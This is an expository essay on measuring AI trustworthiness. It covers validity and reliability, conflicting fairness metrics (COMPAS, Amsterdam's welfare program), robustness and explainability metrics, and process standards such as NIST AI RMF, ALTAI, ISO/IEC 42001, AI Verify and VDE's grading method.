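A buyer who names a quality in a contract, along with the exact edition of the standard that defines it, still has to decide how to measure it. Social scientists have long had the same problem with democracy, political ideology and social status, which nobody can observe directly either. They use measurement theory, which separates deciding what a term means from deciding how to measure it.

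### From a concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply measurement theory to generative AI. Their main example is a test of how much text demeaning to social groups a system produces. It has five steps:

1. **Broad concept.** The researchers start with everything people might mean by "demeaning", about any group.
2. **Precise definition.** They choose particular groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They list observable signs, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and decide how the signs combine into a score. Here they simply add up the occurrences.
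3. **Operationalisation.** They decide who will count the signs (linguists, members of the groups or cheaper crowdworkers) and write instructions and scoring rules.
4. **Score.** They collect a sample of the system's output and apply the procedure to it.
5. **Check.** They look for faults in the definition, the procedure and the scores before anyone relies on them.

Faults can enter at any step, and the remedy depends on which step. A colleague might notice that the list of signs omits slurs, and people with disabilities might object that it omits being called "inspirational". Both faults are in the definition, so more careful counting would not help. If a bug leaves one of the signs out of the total, the definition can stay as it is. The sample can also be at fault, because a score from customer-service chats may not hold when people ask the same system about politics.

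Engineers often go straight from the broad concept to a test. Wallach and colleagues object that this hides decisions where few people will look. For example, a test that simply counts insults gives a mild one the same weight as a comparison to vermin. People who don't program can argue about that choice if it appears in a written definition, but probably not if it appears only in a scoring script.

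### Measurement reliability and construct validity

The check at the end covers a metric's measurement reliability (whether repeated measurement gives the same result) and its construct validity (whether it captures the quality it is named after). Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difference with a person's height. The *n*th measurement is

*ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*

where *h* is the true height and *εₙ* is the error in that measurement. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches the true height. On dating websites they don't average out, because both sexes overstate their height and men do so more. Averaging thousands of profiles would give a very stable answer that is too high, and would exaggerate the difference between men and women. The metric would be reliable without being valid.

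Researchers test a measurement's reliability by repeating it when the quality being measured has probably not changed. A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a system that rated teachers by their pupils' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have improved that much, so neither score was a sound basis for judging him.

Validity is harder to establish because there is usually no true value to compare the measurement with. Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for it. Several of their examples concern American software that selected patients for extra care. It was meant to find those with the greatest needs, but it predicted future medical costs instead.

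| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | The teacher's jump from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content | Does the metric cover the whole quality and nothing else? | Costs leave out needs that nobody treated |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same quality? | Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
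| Discriminant | Does it avoid capturing some other quality? | Costs also reflected access to care, and only 18% of the selected patients were Black |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know about the quality? | Income, as a measure of social status, fits the known link between status and health, but not for wealthy students with low incomes |
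| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers taught to the test once their jobs depended on the scores |

None of these is conclusive alone. Two programs that predict reoffending may agree closely because both count arrests instead of crimes, so their agreement would be poor evidence that either is right. Validity also depends on what the measure is used for. Predicted cost is a bad measure of a patient's needs, but it works well for an insurer planning next year's budget.

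Software that replaces human annotators needs the same checks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies them to language models that grade the output of other models.

### Three fairness metrics

Many fairness metrics start from the idea that a system should treat groups alike, which people can define in several ways. Suppose a city uses a program to flag benefit claims that may contain an error, and officials investigate every flagged claim. A false positive is a correct claim that the program flags, and a false negative is a claim with an error that it misses. To compare younger and older claimants, the city could use any of three metrics:

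- **Demographic parity:** the program flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal false positive rates:** among people whose claims are correct, the program flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal precision:** among the people it flags, the same share of each group turn out to have an error in their claim. Precision is also known as positive predictive value.

If "positive" means qualified, the supermarket's rejection rates of 30% and 10% for qualified applicants are false negative rates, a fourth metric. A system can do well on one of these metrics and badly on another.

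COMPAS is a program that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the program's precision was equal for both groups, meaning that similar shares of the Black and white defendants it rated high risk went on to reoffend. Both claims were true, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why both could be true at once.

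### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova's explanation is an identity that holds for any group and any program that sorts people into two classes:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the city's case, the symbols mean:

- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of correct claims that the program flags
- *p*, the base rate: the share of all claims in the group that contain an error
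- PPV, the precision: the share of flagged claims that contain an error
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of claims with an error that the program misses

The identity follows from counting. In a group of *N* claims, *pN* contain an error, and the program finds *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each one it finds, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV correct claims on average, so the number of false positives is *pN*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the number of correct claims, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out.

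Suppose the program has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups, while half of the younger people's claims contain an error but only a fifth of the older people's do. The identity gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the younger group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the older group. The counts for 1,000 people in each group agree:

| | Younger | Older |
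|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 500 | 200 |
| Errors found | 400 | 160 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 40 |
| Correct claims | 500 | 800 |
| Correct claims flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

A younger person with a correct claim is four times as likely to face an investigation as an older one. The program also fails demographic parity, since it flags 50% of the younger group and 20% of the older group.

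A better program would reduce the harm but would not remove the conflict. If engineers raised precision to 0.95 and cut the false negative rate to 0.05 in both groups, the false positive rate would fall to 0.05 for the younger group and 0.0125 for the older. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 4, but the younger group's rate would still be four times the older group's. When precision and false negative rates are equal, the only part of the identity that differs between the groups is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1 for the younger group and 0.25 for the older. It depends on the claims, so changing the program doesn't affect it. The false positive rates would be equal only if the base rates were equal or if precision reached 1, meaning the program never flagged a correct claim.

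Engineers can instead make the false positive rates match, but this worsens some other metric. The table shows three alternatives to the original program, with the younger group's figure first. An engineer could produce each one by overriding some of the program's results at random.

| Version | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.80 | 50%, 20% |
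| Equal error rates | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.50 | 50%, 32% |
| Equal false positive rates and precision | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.80 | 12.5%, 20% |
| Demographic parity and equal precision | 0.08, 0.05 | 0.68, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.80 | 20%, 20% |

Equalizing the error rates would mean investigating another 120 older people whose claims are correct, without helping anyone in the younger group. Equalizing both the false positive rates and precision would mean missing 400 of the 500 errors in the younger group's claims.

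Demographic parity and equal error rates are even harder to combine. The program flags a share of each group equal to FPR + *p*(1 − FNR − FPR), where *p* is the group's base rate. If both error rates are equal across groups but the base rates differ, the shares can match only when 1 − FNR − FPR is zero. The program is then useless for finding errors, because it flags the same share of claims with errors as of correct claims.

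Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered three fairness conditions. The first is that a given score means the same thing in both groups, so that a score of 0.7, for example, means a 70% chance of reoffending in either one. The second is that people who go on to reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof applies however the scores are produced, including when a judge estimates risk without a computer.

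In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 COMPAS defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, this difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2 because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

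A base rate is also a measurement and may lack validity. COMPAS's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the gap between the base rates of 51% and 39% comes from policing. The identity would still hold, but better data on crimes could narrow the gap, which a better prediction program cannot do.

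### Amsterdam's choice of metric

Amsterdam built a program much like the one in the example, called Smart Check, to flag welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and designed tests that the city ran on its own data. Four metrics for the first version of the program pointed in different directions:

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Group worse off |
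|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positives as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

The city decided to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the second metric, the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged (1 minus precision), because they thought it concerned the program's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

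Their reason was good, but it better supports using the false positive rate. The city's metric divides by everyone in a group, including people whose applications did warrant investigation. That metric was about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants. The false positive rate, which divides only by people who had done nothing wrong, was 1.7 times as high.

When the city tried the first version on recent applications, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Engineers then gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, which removed most of the disparity by nationality. But this improvement did not carry over to a live pilot from June to August 2023, in which the program wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city abandoned the pilot that November.

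When base rates differ, the identity rules out complete equality, but bias on one metric can still be reduced without increasing it on the others. In the benefit-claims example, the better program narrowed the gap in false positive rates without widening the gap in precision or in the share flagged. Lighthouse Reports therefore went too far in concluding that reducing bias on one metric always increases it on another. A trade-off was still likely in Amsterdam, because changing the weights of old cases gave the program no new information about applicants.

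### Approximate fairness

Few organisations insist on exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) allowed gaps of up to 5 percentage points between groups in precision, false positive rates and false negative rates. Many combinations of values satisfied all three limits, as long as the base rates differed by less than about 20 points. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which the practical trade-offs were also smaller than the impossibility theorems imply.

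Bell and colleagues also tested their idea on five real datasets. In New York employment data, they could satisfy the limits however many people they selected. In results from a Ukrainian-language exam, they could not satisfy them at all, although the base rates for girls and boys were only 6 points apart (4% and 11%). Small gaps can therefore be a problem when the outcome is rare. Their search also used the true outcomes, so it showed that a fair selection existed, but not that an engineer could train a program to find it.

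These results are consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Evaluators still have to decide how large a gap to accept. With false positive rates of 0.05 and 0.0125, the improved benefits program passes a limit of 5 percentage points on the difference, yet younger people with correct claims are still four times as likely to be investigated. The same program would fail a limit on the ratio. Choosing between these limits is as much a decision about values as choosing the metric.

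*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. Each criterion in its basic theorem compares one average between two groups. Two groups can have the same average score but a different spread, or the same average and spread but different numbers of extreme scores. Whenever the groups' data differ, some further criterion will detect the difference, even if the base rates are equal. Adding well-chosen criteria reduces the largest difference that could remain, but in the worst case never to zero.

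This result counts every statistical difference between groups as a failure, which limits its importance. For example, if younger people filed more of their claims on Tuesdays, that would violate some criterion, but hardly anyone would call it unfair. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness that doesn't name a metric, but a city that wants to prevent a few specific harms can still measure those.

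### Robustness depends on the disturbances

To measure robustness, testers have to choose which disturbances to test, and researchers disagree about which ones count. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) includes noisy signals, missing data and sensor failure. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a strand of computer science that uses "robustness" to mean resistance to deliberate attacks and treats performance on unfamiliar data separately, as "generalization".

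The choice of test conditions can greatly change a robustness score. Suppose a wristband with two motion sensors recognises its wearer's activity correctly 92% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 88% when the signals are noisy, 60% when one sensor fails and 15% when somebody tampers with the data. A tester who reports the worst result would give 88% after testing noise alone, but 15% after testing all three conditions.

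How the results are summarised also matters. The average accuracy under noise and sensor failure is 74%. If a sensor fails 1% of the time and nothing else goes wrong, overall accuracy is 0.99 × 92% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 91.7%. That figure would suit someone who counts steps for fun, but a hospital that uses the wristband to detect falls would need the 60% figure, because a patient may fall while the sensor is broken.

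Some testers report robustness as the share of normal performance that a system keeps during a disturbance. The wristband's accuracy falls from 92% to 60% when a sensor fails, so it keeps 65% of its accuracy. A rival whose accuracy falls from 65% to 59% keeps 91%, so it appears far more robust, although it is less accurate in both conditions. A program that guesses at random would keep all its accuracy. A useful report therefore gives the performance with and without each disturbance, and the disturbance's strength.

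Testers can measure accuracy only under the deliberate attacks they try, so even a complete report may overstate accuracy against a cleverer attacker.

### Explainability: fidelity and understanding

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) describes three kinds of explainability metric. The first needs no users, the second measures what people learn from an explanation, and the third tests the explanation in its final application. Most work in computer science relies on the first kind because it is cheaper. This kind includes fidelity metrics, which measure how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the system's decision.

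Suppose a program highlights the parts of a heart trace that led to its diagnosis. One way to estimate fidelity is to delete the highlighted parts and see whether the diagnosis changes. Another is to build artificial traces in which the relevant part is known, and measure how much of it the highlighting covers. The two methods can give different results for the same explanation. Deleting part of a trace may change the diagnosis only because the altered trace looks unlike any real one, while the second method relies on the program using the part its designers intended.

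Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by asking 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial graphs. Each participant saw graphs highlighted at one fixed level, covering 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the region that decided the answer. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the participants made 20 predictions without it.

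People predicted less accurately at 70% fidelity than at 100%, but lowering it to 55% made no further difference. The experiment did not establish whether 85% worked as well as 100%. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. An engineer who raised fidelity from 55% to 70% could report a clear improvement on the metric, but this experiment gives no evidence that users would understand more.

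The experiment also showed that understanding is hard to measure. Some participants predicted the AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked which one the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct, so a satisfaction survey would be least useful where explanations are poor. Because the task was artificial, participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject. A cardiologist reading a real heart trace might notice a bad explanation that these participants could not.

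In experiments with 3,800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*) found that people who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A buyer who wants staff to catch errors should test that directly, since neither fidelity nor the ability to predict the system is a safe substitute. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, sensibly assesses fidelity and ease of human interpretation separately.

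### Should contested qualities have numbers at all?

Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people have different, sometimes conflicting, ideas of it. They interpret the COMPAS dispute as a disagreement about values. Equal precision gives a high-risk rating the same meaning for everyone, while equal error rates mean that both groups bear comparable mistakes, and no calculation can determine which matters more. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

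Giving such a concept a number raises several concerns. Metrics that compare groups leave out much of what philosophers and lawyers discuss, including redress for past injustice, and can miss unfairness to individuals. A rival approach requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but how to define "similar" is just as contested. Technical language can shut out the people a decision affects, and officials may stop examining a system once it is labelled "fair". Mehrotra and colleagues add that those with the power to define trustworthiness shape what it comes to mean.

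Jacobs and Wallach accept that researchers can try to measure fairness, but ask them to state which idea of fairness a metric represents, so that others can reject the idea as well as the arithmetic. Without a written definition, somebody still chooses what fairness means, but the choice is harder for others to see.

In *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) argue that ethical guidelines provide no way to quantify trustworthiness and that organisations' self-assessments are subjective. They instead arrange the European requirements for trustworthy AI as a network and analyse it with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. This makes the calculation repeatable, but people still decide what goes into the network and how to connect it, so the result remains partly subjective even though it looks more technical.

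Amsterdam's experience supports the use of explicit metrics. The city had written down its definition of fairness, so outsiders could test the program against it and argue for a different definition. Rotterdam, which used a similar program, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the program flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam also learned from its figures that its human caseworkers had been wrongly investigating women more often than men. When the city dropped the program, it removed one source of bias but returned the decisions to those caseworkers.

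An explicit metric is better than a hidden judgement if the people it affects can see its definition, have a realistic chance of changing it, and can raise objections it does not cover. Even if Amsterdam had divided needless investigations evenly between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, an applicant could reasonably have asked why a suspected mistake on a form should lead to a home visit.

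## What do process metrics count, and can they be combined into one rating?

Process metrics count decisions, reviews, tests and complaints, along with the documents these produce. Suppose an Amsterdam welfare applicant asks why a suspected mistake on a form led to a home visit. A record of who approved home visits, what else they considered and how often complaints have changed a decision would help more than a false positive rate, which doesn't answer the applicant's question.

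These documents let an auditor check a process without running the system or reading its code. The same check also works for very different systems. An auditor can ask whether every identified risk has a named owner for a chatbot or for a program that steers a crane, but can calculate a false positive rate only for a system that sorts cases into classes. Some qualities also can't be tested directly. For example, accountability depends on whether somebody answers for a system's results and can correct them, which an auditor can't learn by running the system on test inputs.

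Suppose an insurer uses a program to decide storm-damage claims from photographs of roofs. Claims handlers can override the program, and homeowners can complain. The instrument the insurer uses determines what counts as evidence that it manages this process well.

### Four instruments and their evidence

NIST's 2023 framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 22 subcategories under MEASURE. Under subcategory 2.8, an organisation examines and documents the risks associated with transparency and accountability. NIST's companion guidance, *Measure*, suggests evidence such as how often staff override the system, how many people complain and how long they wait for a reply. It also recommends recording each "go" or "no-go" decision by the people accountable for it. The insurer could show a quarterly table of overrides and complaints, plus the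 signed decision to launch the program.

An override rate means little without an outcome metric to compare it with. If handlers override 2% of the program's rejections, the program may be nearly always right, or the handlers may be approving whatever it decides. Suppose roof inspectors re-examine a random sample of 500 of the program's rejections, including overridden ones, and find that 40 (8%) were wrong. The handlers are then catching at most about a quarter of the errors.

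The MEASURE subcategories also differ in how much they demand. Under subcategory 2.6, an organisation must demonstrate that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. Under 2.11, it only has to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. An insurer that documents that its program wrongly rejects twice as many valid claims from poor districts as from other districts has met the literal requirement of 2.11. Acting on the finding belongs to the separate MANAGE function. A count of completed MEASURE subcategories would therefore combine some that require a satisfactory result with others that require only a documented evaluation.

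Under subcategory 1.1, one of the most useful items, an organisation documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. According to NIST's guidance, the organisation should also justify each omission and list the metrics it considered but did not use. An insurer that tested only overall accuracy would have to write that it did not compare districts, and an auditor could ask why.

ALTAI, the European checklist, is a self-assessment. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). One question in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) is whether the organisation has provided a "stop button" or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. The insurer can simply answer yes. A sceptical colleague would want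 the record of a drill showing who stopped the program, how many minutes it took, and what happened to the claims already in the queue.

The online version of ALTAI turns the answers into a chart of the system's adherence to the seven European requirements and recommends improvements. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* explains that the results are confidential and that the experts do not guarantee that a system that does well meets the requirements. Confidentiality suits a team looking for its own weaknesses, because the team gains nothing by exaggerating. It also makes the chart poor evidence for a buyer, who sees it only if the vendor shares it and has no independent check on the answers.

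By contrast, outside auditors can certify an organisation against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. Its Annex A lists controls, or measures for managing AI, which include operating and monitoring an AI system (A.6.2.6) and recording event logs (A.6.2.8). The insurer could offer three linked documents as evidence: a monitoring plan that sets the error rate at which somebody must act, a log entry showing that the program crossed that rate on 3 March, and a ticket showing who investigated. The link matters more than any one document because it shows that the plan worked on a particular day.

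ISO's management-system standards share a clause under which each organisation decides what to monitor, how and how often. One certified insurer might therefore track wrongly rejected claims while another mainly tracks how long its program takes to respond. Their certificates would show that both manage AI systematically, but would give a homeowner no reason to expect the same error rate from both.

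Singapore's AI Verify specifies evidence in more detail than the other three instruments. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 process checks under 11 principles. Each check lists a desired outcome, a process for achieving it, and the evidence that would confirm the process was carried out. Under check 1.1.1, for example, a company designs an in-house policy on what to tell consumers about its AI, and the evidence is the policy document. The assessor answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each check and can add an explanation.

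A policy document doesn't show that any homeowner received a clear explanation. Papademas and colleagues warn of "ethicswashing", in which an organisation displays a commitment to ethics without doing anything substantial, and a check like 1.1.1 is easy to satisfy in that way. Check 3.4.1 is harder to fake because the AI Verify Foundation's guidance for it calls for logs of the system's inputs and outputs, including whether a person accepted or rejected its recommendation. An auditor can pick 50 claims from the log and compare them with the letters that homeowners received.

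A company that has done the work for one instrument may want to reuse it for another. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) links AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, but only coarsely. One row pairs seven ISO controls, including those on monitoring and event logs, with 31 AI Verify entries, without showing which entry matches which control or how closely. The *Crosswalk* also uses a twelfth heading, "Organisational Considerations", which is not among the 11 principles in the framework's May 2025 edition. The insurer's compliance staff would have to work out where the items under that heading went.

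### From a value to a grade

VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, has published a method for converting such evidence into grades. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, also known as VDE SPEC 90012, describe it as a possible basis for a trust label on products. The model for the label was the A-to-G energy rating on household appliances, according to VDE (2022). VCIO stands for the method's four levels:

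- A **value** is a general concern. The specification covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability.
- A **criterion** is a condition that helps to decide whether a system fulfils the value.
- An **indicator** is a question whose answer is a sign of whether the system meets the criterion.
- An **observable** is a possible answer that an assessor can check. Each observable has a grade, from A (best) to G (worst).

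The insurer's transparency grade shows how the levels connect. Transparency has four criteria: documentation of the data sets, documentation of how the system operates, intelligibility, and access for outsiders. The criterion on data sets has two indicators, and one is whether the developer documented the data's origin. To get an A, the insurer needs structured datasheets that detail who collected the roof photographs and how they collected and handled them. Datasheets with gaps earn a lower grade, general remarks about the origin earn a still lower one, and no documentation earns a G.

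The way back up is arithmetic. An A is worth 0 points, a B 1, and so on to 6 for a G. The assessor averages the indicators to grade each criterion, then averages the criteria to grade the value, rounding to a whole number both times. Suppose the insurer has perfect datasheets but has never analysed the photographs for gaps or bias, which is the subject of the other indicator for data sets:

| Level | Grades and points | Average | Result |
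|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion: documentation of data sets | Origin A (0), characteristics G (6) | 3 | D |
| Value: transparency | Data sets D (3), operation A (0), intelligibility C (2), access B (1) | 1.5, rounded to 2 | C |

The averages have several exceptions. A G on a "negative anchor" indicator gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a "positive anchor" gives it an A. For instance, if the insurer can justify its claim that its data contain no personal information, it gets an A for protecting personal data. Assessors can skip indicators that don't apply. When a product has several parts, such as two collections of photographs, the worst answer counts.

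The method makes a grade traceable, so a homeowners' association that disputes the C can follow it down to the missing analysis and argue about that. The AI Ethics Impact Group, which introduced the model in 2020, acknowledged that nobody can deduce the criteria from a value or the observables from an indicator, so people have to make value judgements at every level (passage reproduced in Hauschke and Hildebrandt).

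Some of those judgements are hard to notice because they follow from how the tree is structured. All criteria have equal weight, but they have different numbers of indicators. Before rounding, the origin of the data makes up one eighth of the transparency grade, because it is one of two indicators in one of four criteria. The suitability of explanations for the people affected by a decision makes up only one sixteenth, because it is one of four indicators for intelligibility. A homeowner whose claim was rejected would probably give the explanations more weight than the origin of the data.

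Rounding twice can also make the transparency rating depend on which criteria the Bs fall under. Suppose a product has 10 As and two Bs on the 12 transparency indicators. If one B is under data sets and the other under operation, which have two indicators each, both criteria average 0.5 and round to a B. The four criteria then average 0.5, so transparency also rounds to a B. If one B is instead under intelligibility and the other under access, which have four indicators each, both criteria average 0.25 and round to an A, so transparency gets an A.

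The label for fairness is more troubling. It covers three criteria: assuring fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. A product with a G for the first and an A for the other two averages 2 points, which is a C. An insurer that paid its data labellers well and used little electricity could therefore advertise a C for fairness even if its developers did nothing to prevent discrimination. Good pay and low electricity use don't help a homeowner whose valid claim the program rejects. The specification allows a bad indicator to give a whole criterion a low rating, but it has no similar rule for how a bad criterion affects the label.

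Many of the observables also measure effort more than effect. An interface gets the top grade if its designers based it on feedback from users and affected people, for example by testing it with them. This probably improves the interface, but the grade doesn't measure how many people understood it.

### One score, a profile or a set of minimums

VDE's method stops at five grades, one for each value. A buyer who has to choose between two products may want to go further and combine them. Suppose two claims programs have scores from 0 to 1 for accuracy, security and fairness. System A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, while system B scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The winner depends on how the buyer combines the scores:

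| Rule | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.67 | A |
| Average with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | B |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.62 | 0.66 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | 0.60 | B |

If fairness has weight *w* and the other two characteristics share the rest equally, the weighted averages are:

A = 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* = 0.9 − 0.6*w*

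B = 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.6*w* = 0.7 − 0.1*w*

They are equal when *w* is 0.4. A buyer should choose A if they give fairness less weight than that, and B if they give it more. Further testing of the programs can't show which weight is right, because the weight expresses how much fairness matters compared with accuracy and security. Equal weights are also a choice, and they favor A, so A's vendor has a reason to call them neutral. Buyers can protect themselves by fixing the weights before they see any scores.

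Averages also depend on how each scale spaces its scores. Suppose another laboratory agrees that B is fairer than A but uses a scale that separates them more, giving A 0.2 and B 0.7. With equal weights, A now averages 0.67 and B 0.70, which puts B ahead. The laboratories agree about which system is better on each characteristic but disagree about which is better overall. An average makes sense only if a tenth of a point matters as much for fairness as for security, and hardly anyone designs the scales with that in mind.

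A's lead under equal weights is also small, at 0.033. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is larger than the lead. Even if the original scores were exactly right, measuring both systems again would put B ahead about one time in five.

A buyer who counts completed checks gives more weight to the principles with more checks, without having chosen to. AI Verify has 15 checks for transparency, 17 for safety, 6 for fairness and 1 for explainability. A company that completed every check except the six on fairness could report 94% completion. The AI Verify Foundation does not encourage this. Its *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explains that the framework sets no ethical standards and has no pass or fail. The Foundation's *How it works* describes software that produces reports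 with separate charts, such as a pie chart for the safety criteria.

Separate results for each characteristic form a profile. A profile of A and B shows that A is stronger on accuracy and security and much weaker on fairness, so readers can apply their own weights. Sometimes weights are unnecessary. If a system C scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, it would match or beat both A and B on every characteristic, and any sensible rule would rate it highest. But profiles can take a lot of work to read. Someone comparing 40 products on 12 characteristics has 480 figures to consider and may look only at the few that are easiest to understand.

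Minimum thresholds narrow the list without letting strength in one area make up for weakness in another. If the insurer requires at least 0.5 on every characteristic, A fails and B passes. But this threshold rejects a score of 0.49 and treats 0.51 the same as 0.99. It may also give vendors little reason to improve once they pass. The result also depends on the level someone chooses, since both systems pass at 0.25 and both fail at 0.65. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grades, but they note that companies, users and public authorities can set their own.

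The best rule for combining scores depends on whether one quality can compensate for another. A slightly slower program may be acceptable if it costs less, so averaging speed and cost is reasonable. But excellent security doesn't help a homeowner who is denied a valid claim because of where she lives. For a purchase like the insurer's, it makes sense to set minimums for fairness and security first, compare the remaining products by their profiles, and use a weighted score only to break ties. Some test reports already suit this approach. For example, the final report under VDE's *MISSION KI*, a newer German quality standard, gives the degree of compliance with the quality requirements and identifies areas for improvement, which is more useful to a buyer than a single letter grade.

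### Does good process lead to good outcomes?

A grade built from process metrics helps a homeowner only if the processes change what the program does. A review protects her only if staff carry it out, it reveals the fault, and somebody fixes that fault. Suppose the insurer completes 95% of its planned reviews, each completed review has a 50% chance of revealing a given fault, and managers fix 60% of the faults they hear about. The reviews then remove 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 29%, of the faults. The completion rate is the easiest of the three figures to collect, but the least informative about how many faults are removed.

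Older management standards offer some guidance. In 2010 David Levine and Michael Toffel published a study of nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that had adopted ISO 9001, ISO's standard for quality management, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the sales and payrolls of those that survived grew faster. The standard was associated with much weaker benefits for worker safety, which is not its main purpose. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching similar companies can't rule out that better managers were more likely to adopt the standard.

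Surgery is a closer parallel to an AI checklist, because the completed form is the process metric and a patient's death is the outcome. In 2009, surgeons reported that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. Researchers in Ontario later compared the months before and after 101 hospitals adopted checklists. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and staff in the smaller study may have had more training and support in using the list. Neither study randomly chose which hospitals would use the checklist, so other changes may have affected the results. Still, the contrast suggests that a process that worked in a few committed organisations may not work as well when everybody has to adopt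 it.

In one AI case, Amsterdam did much of what a process checklist would recommend for its welfare program, but the program was still biased in its pilot. A high process score would therefore have been a poor predictor of the program's behaviour. The process did help prevent the biased program from being used more widely. An evaluation of only finished systems would miss this benefit because it would exclude cancelled ones.

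A proper test of whether process grades predict AI performance would start by grading, say, 200 systems that do similar work. Testers who didn't know the grades would then run every system, including any that their owners had cancelled, on the same cases and measure its error rates. If systems with higher grades made fewer errors, researchers would still need to find out whether the process was responsible or whether skilled teams tend to have both good processes and good systems. Randomly choosing which teams receive an audit first would help separate the two explanations. The results could also show which process items matter. If event logs predicted low error rates and policy documents did not, giving them equal weight in a rating would be hard to defend.

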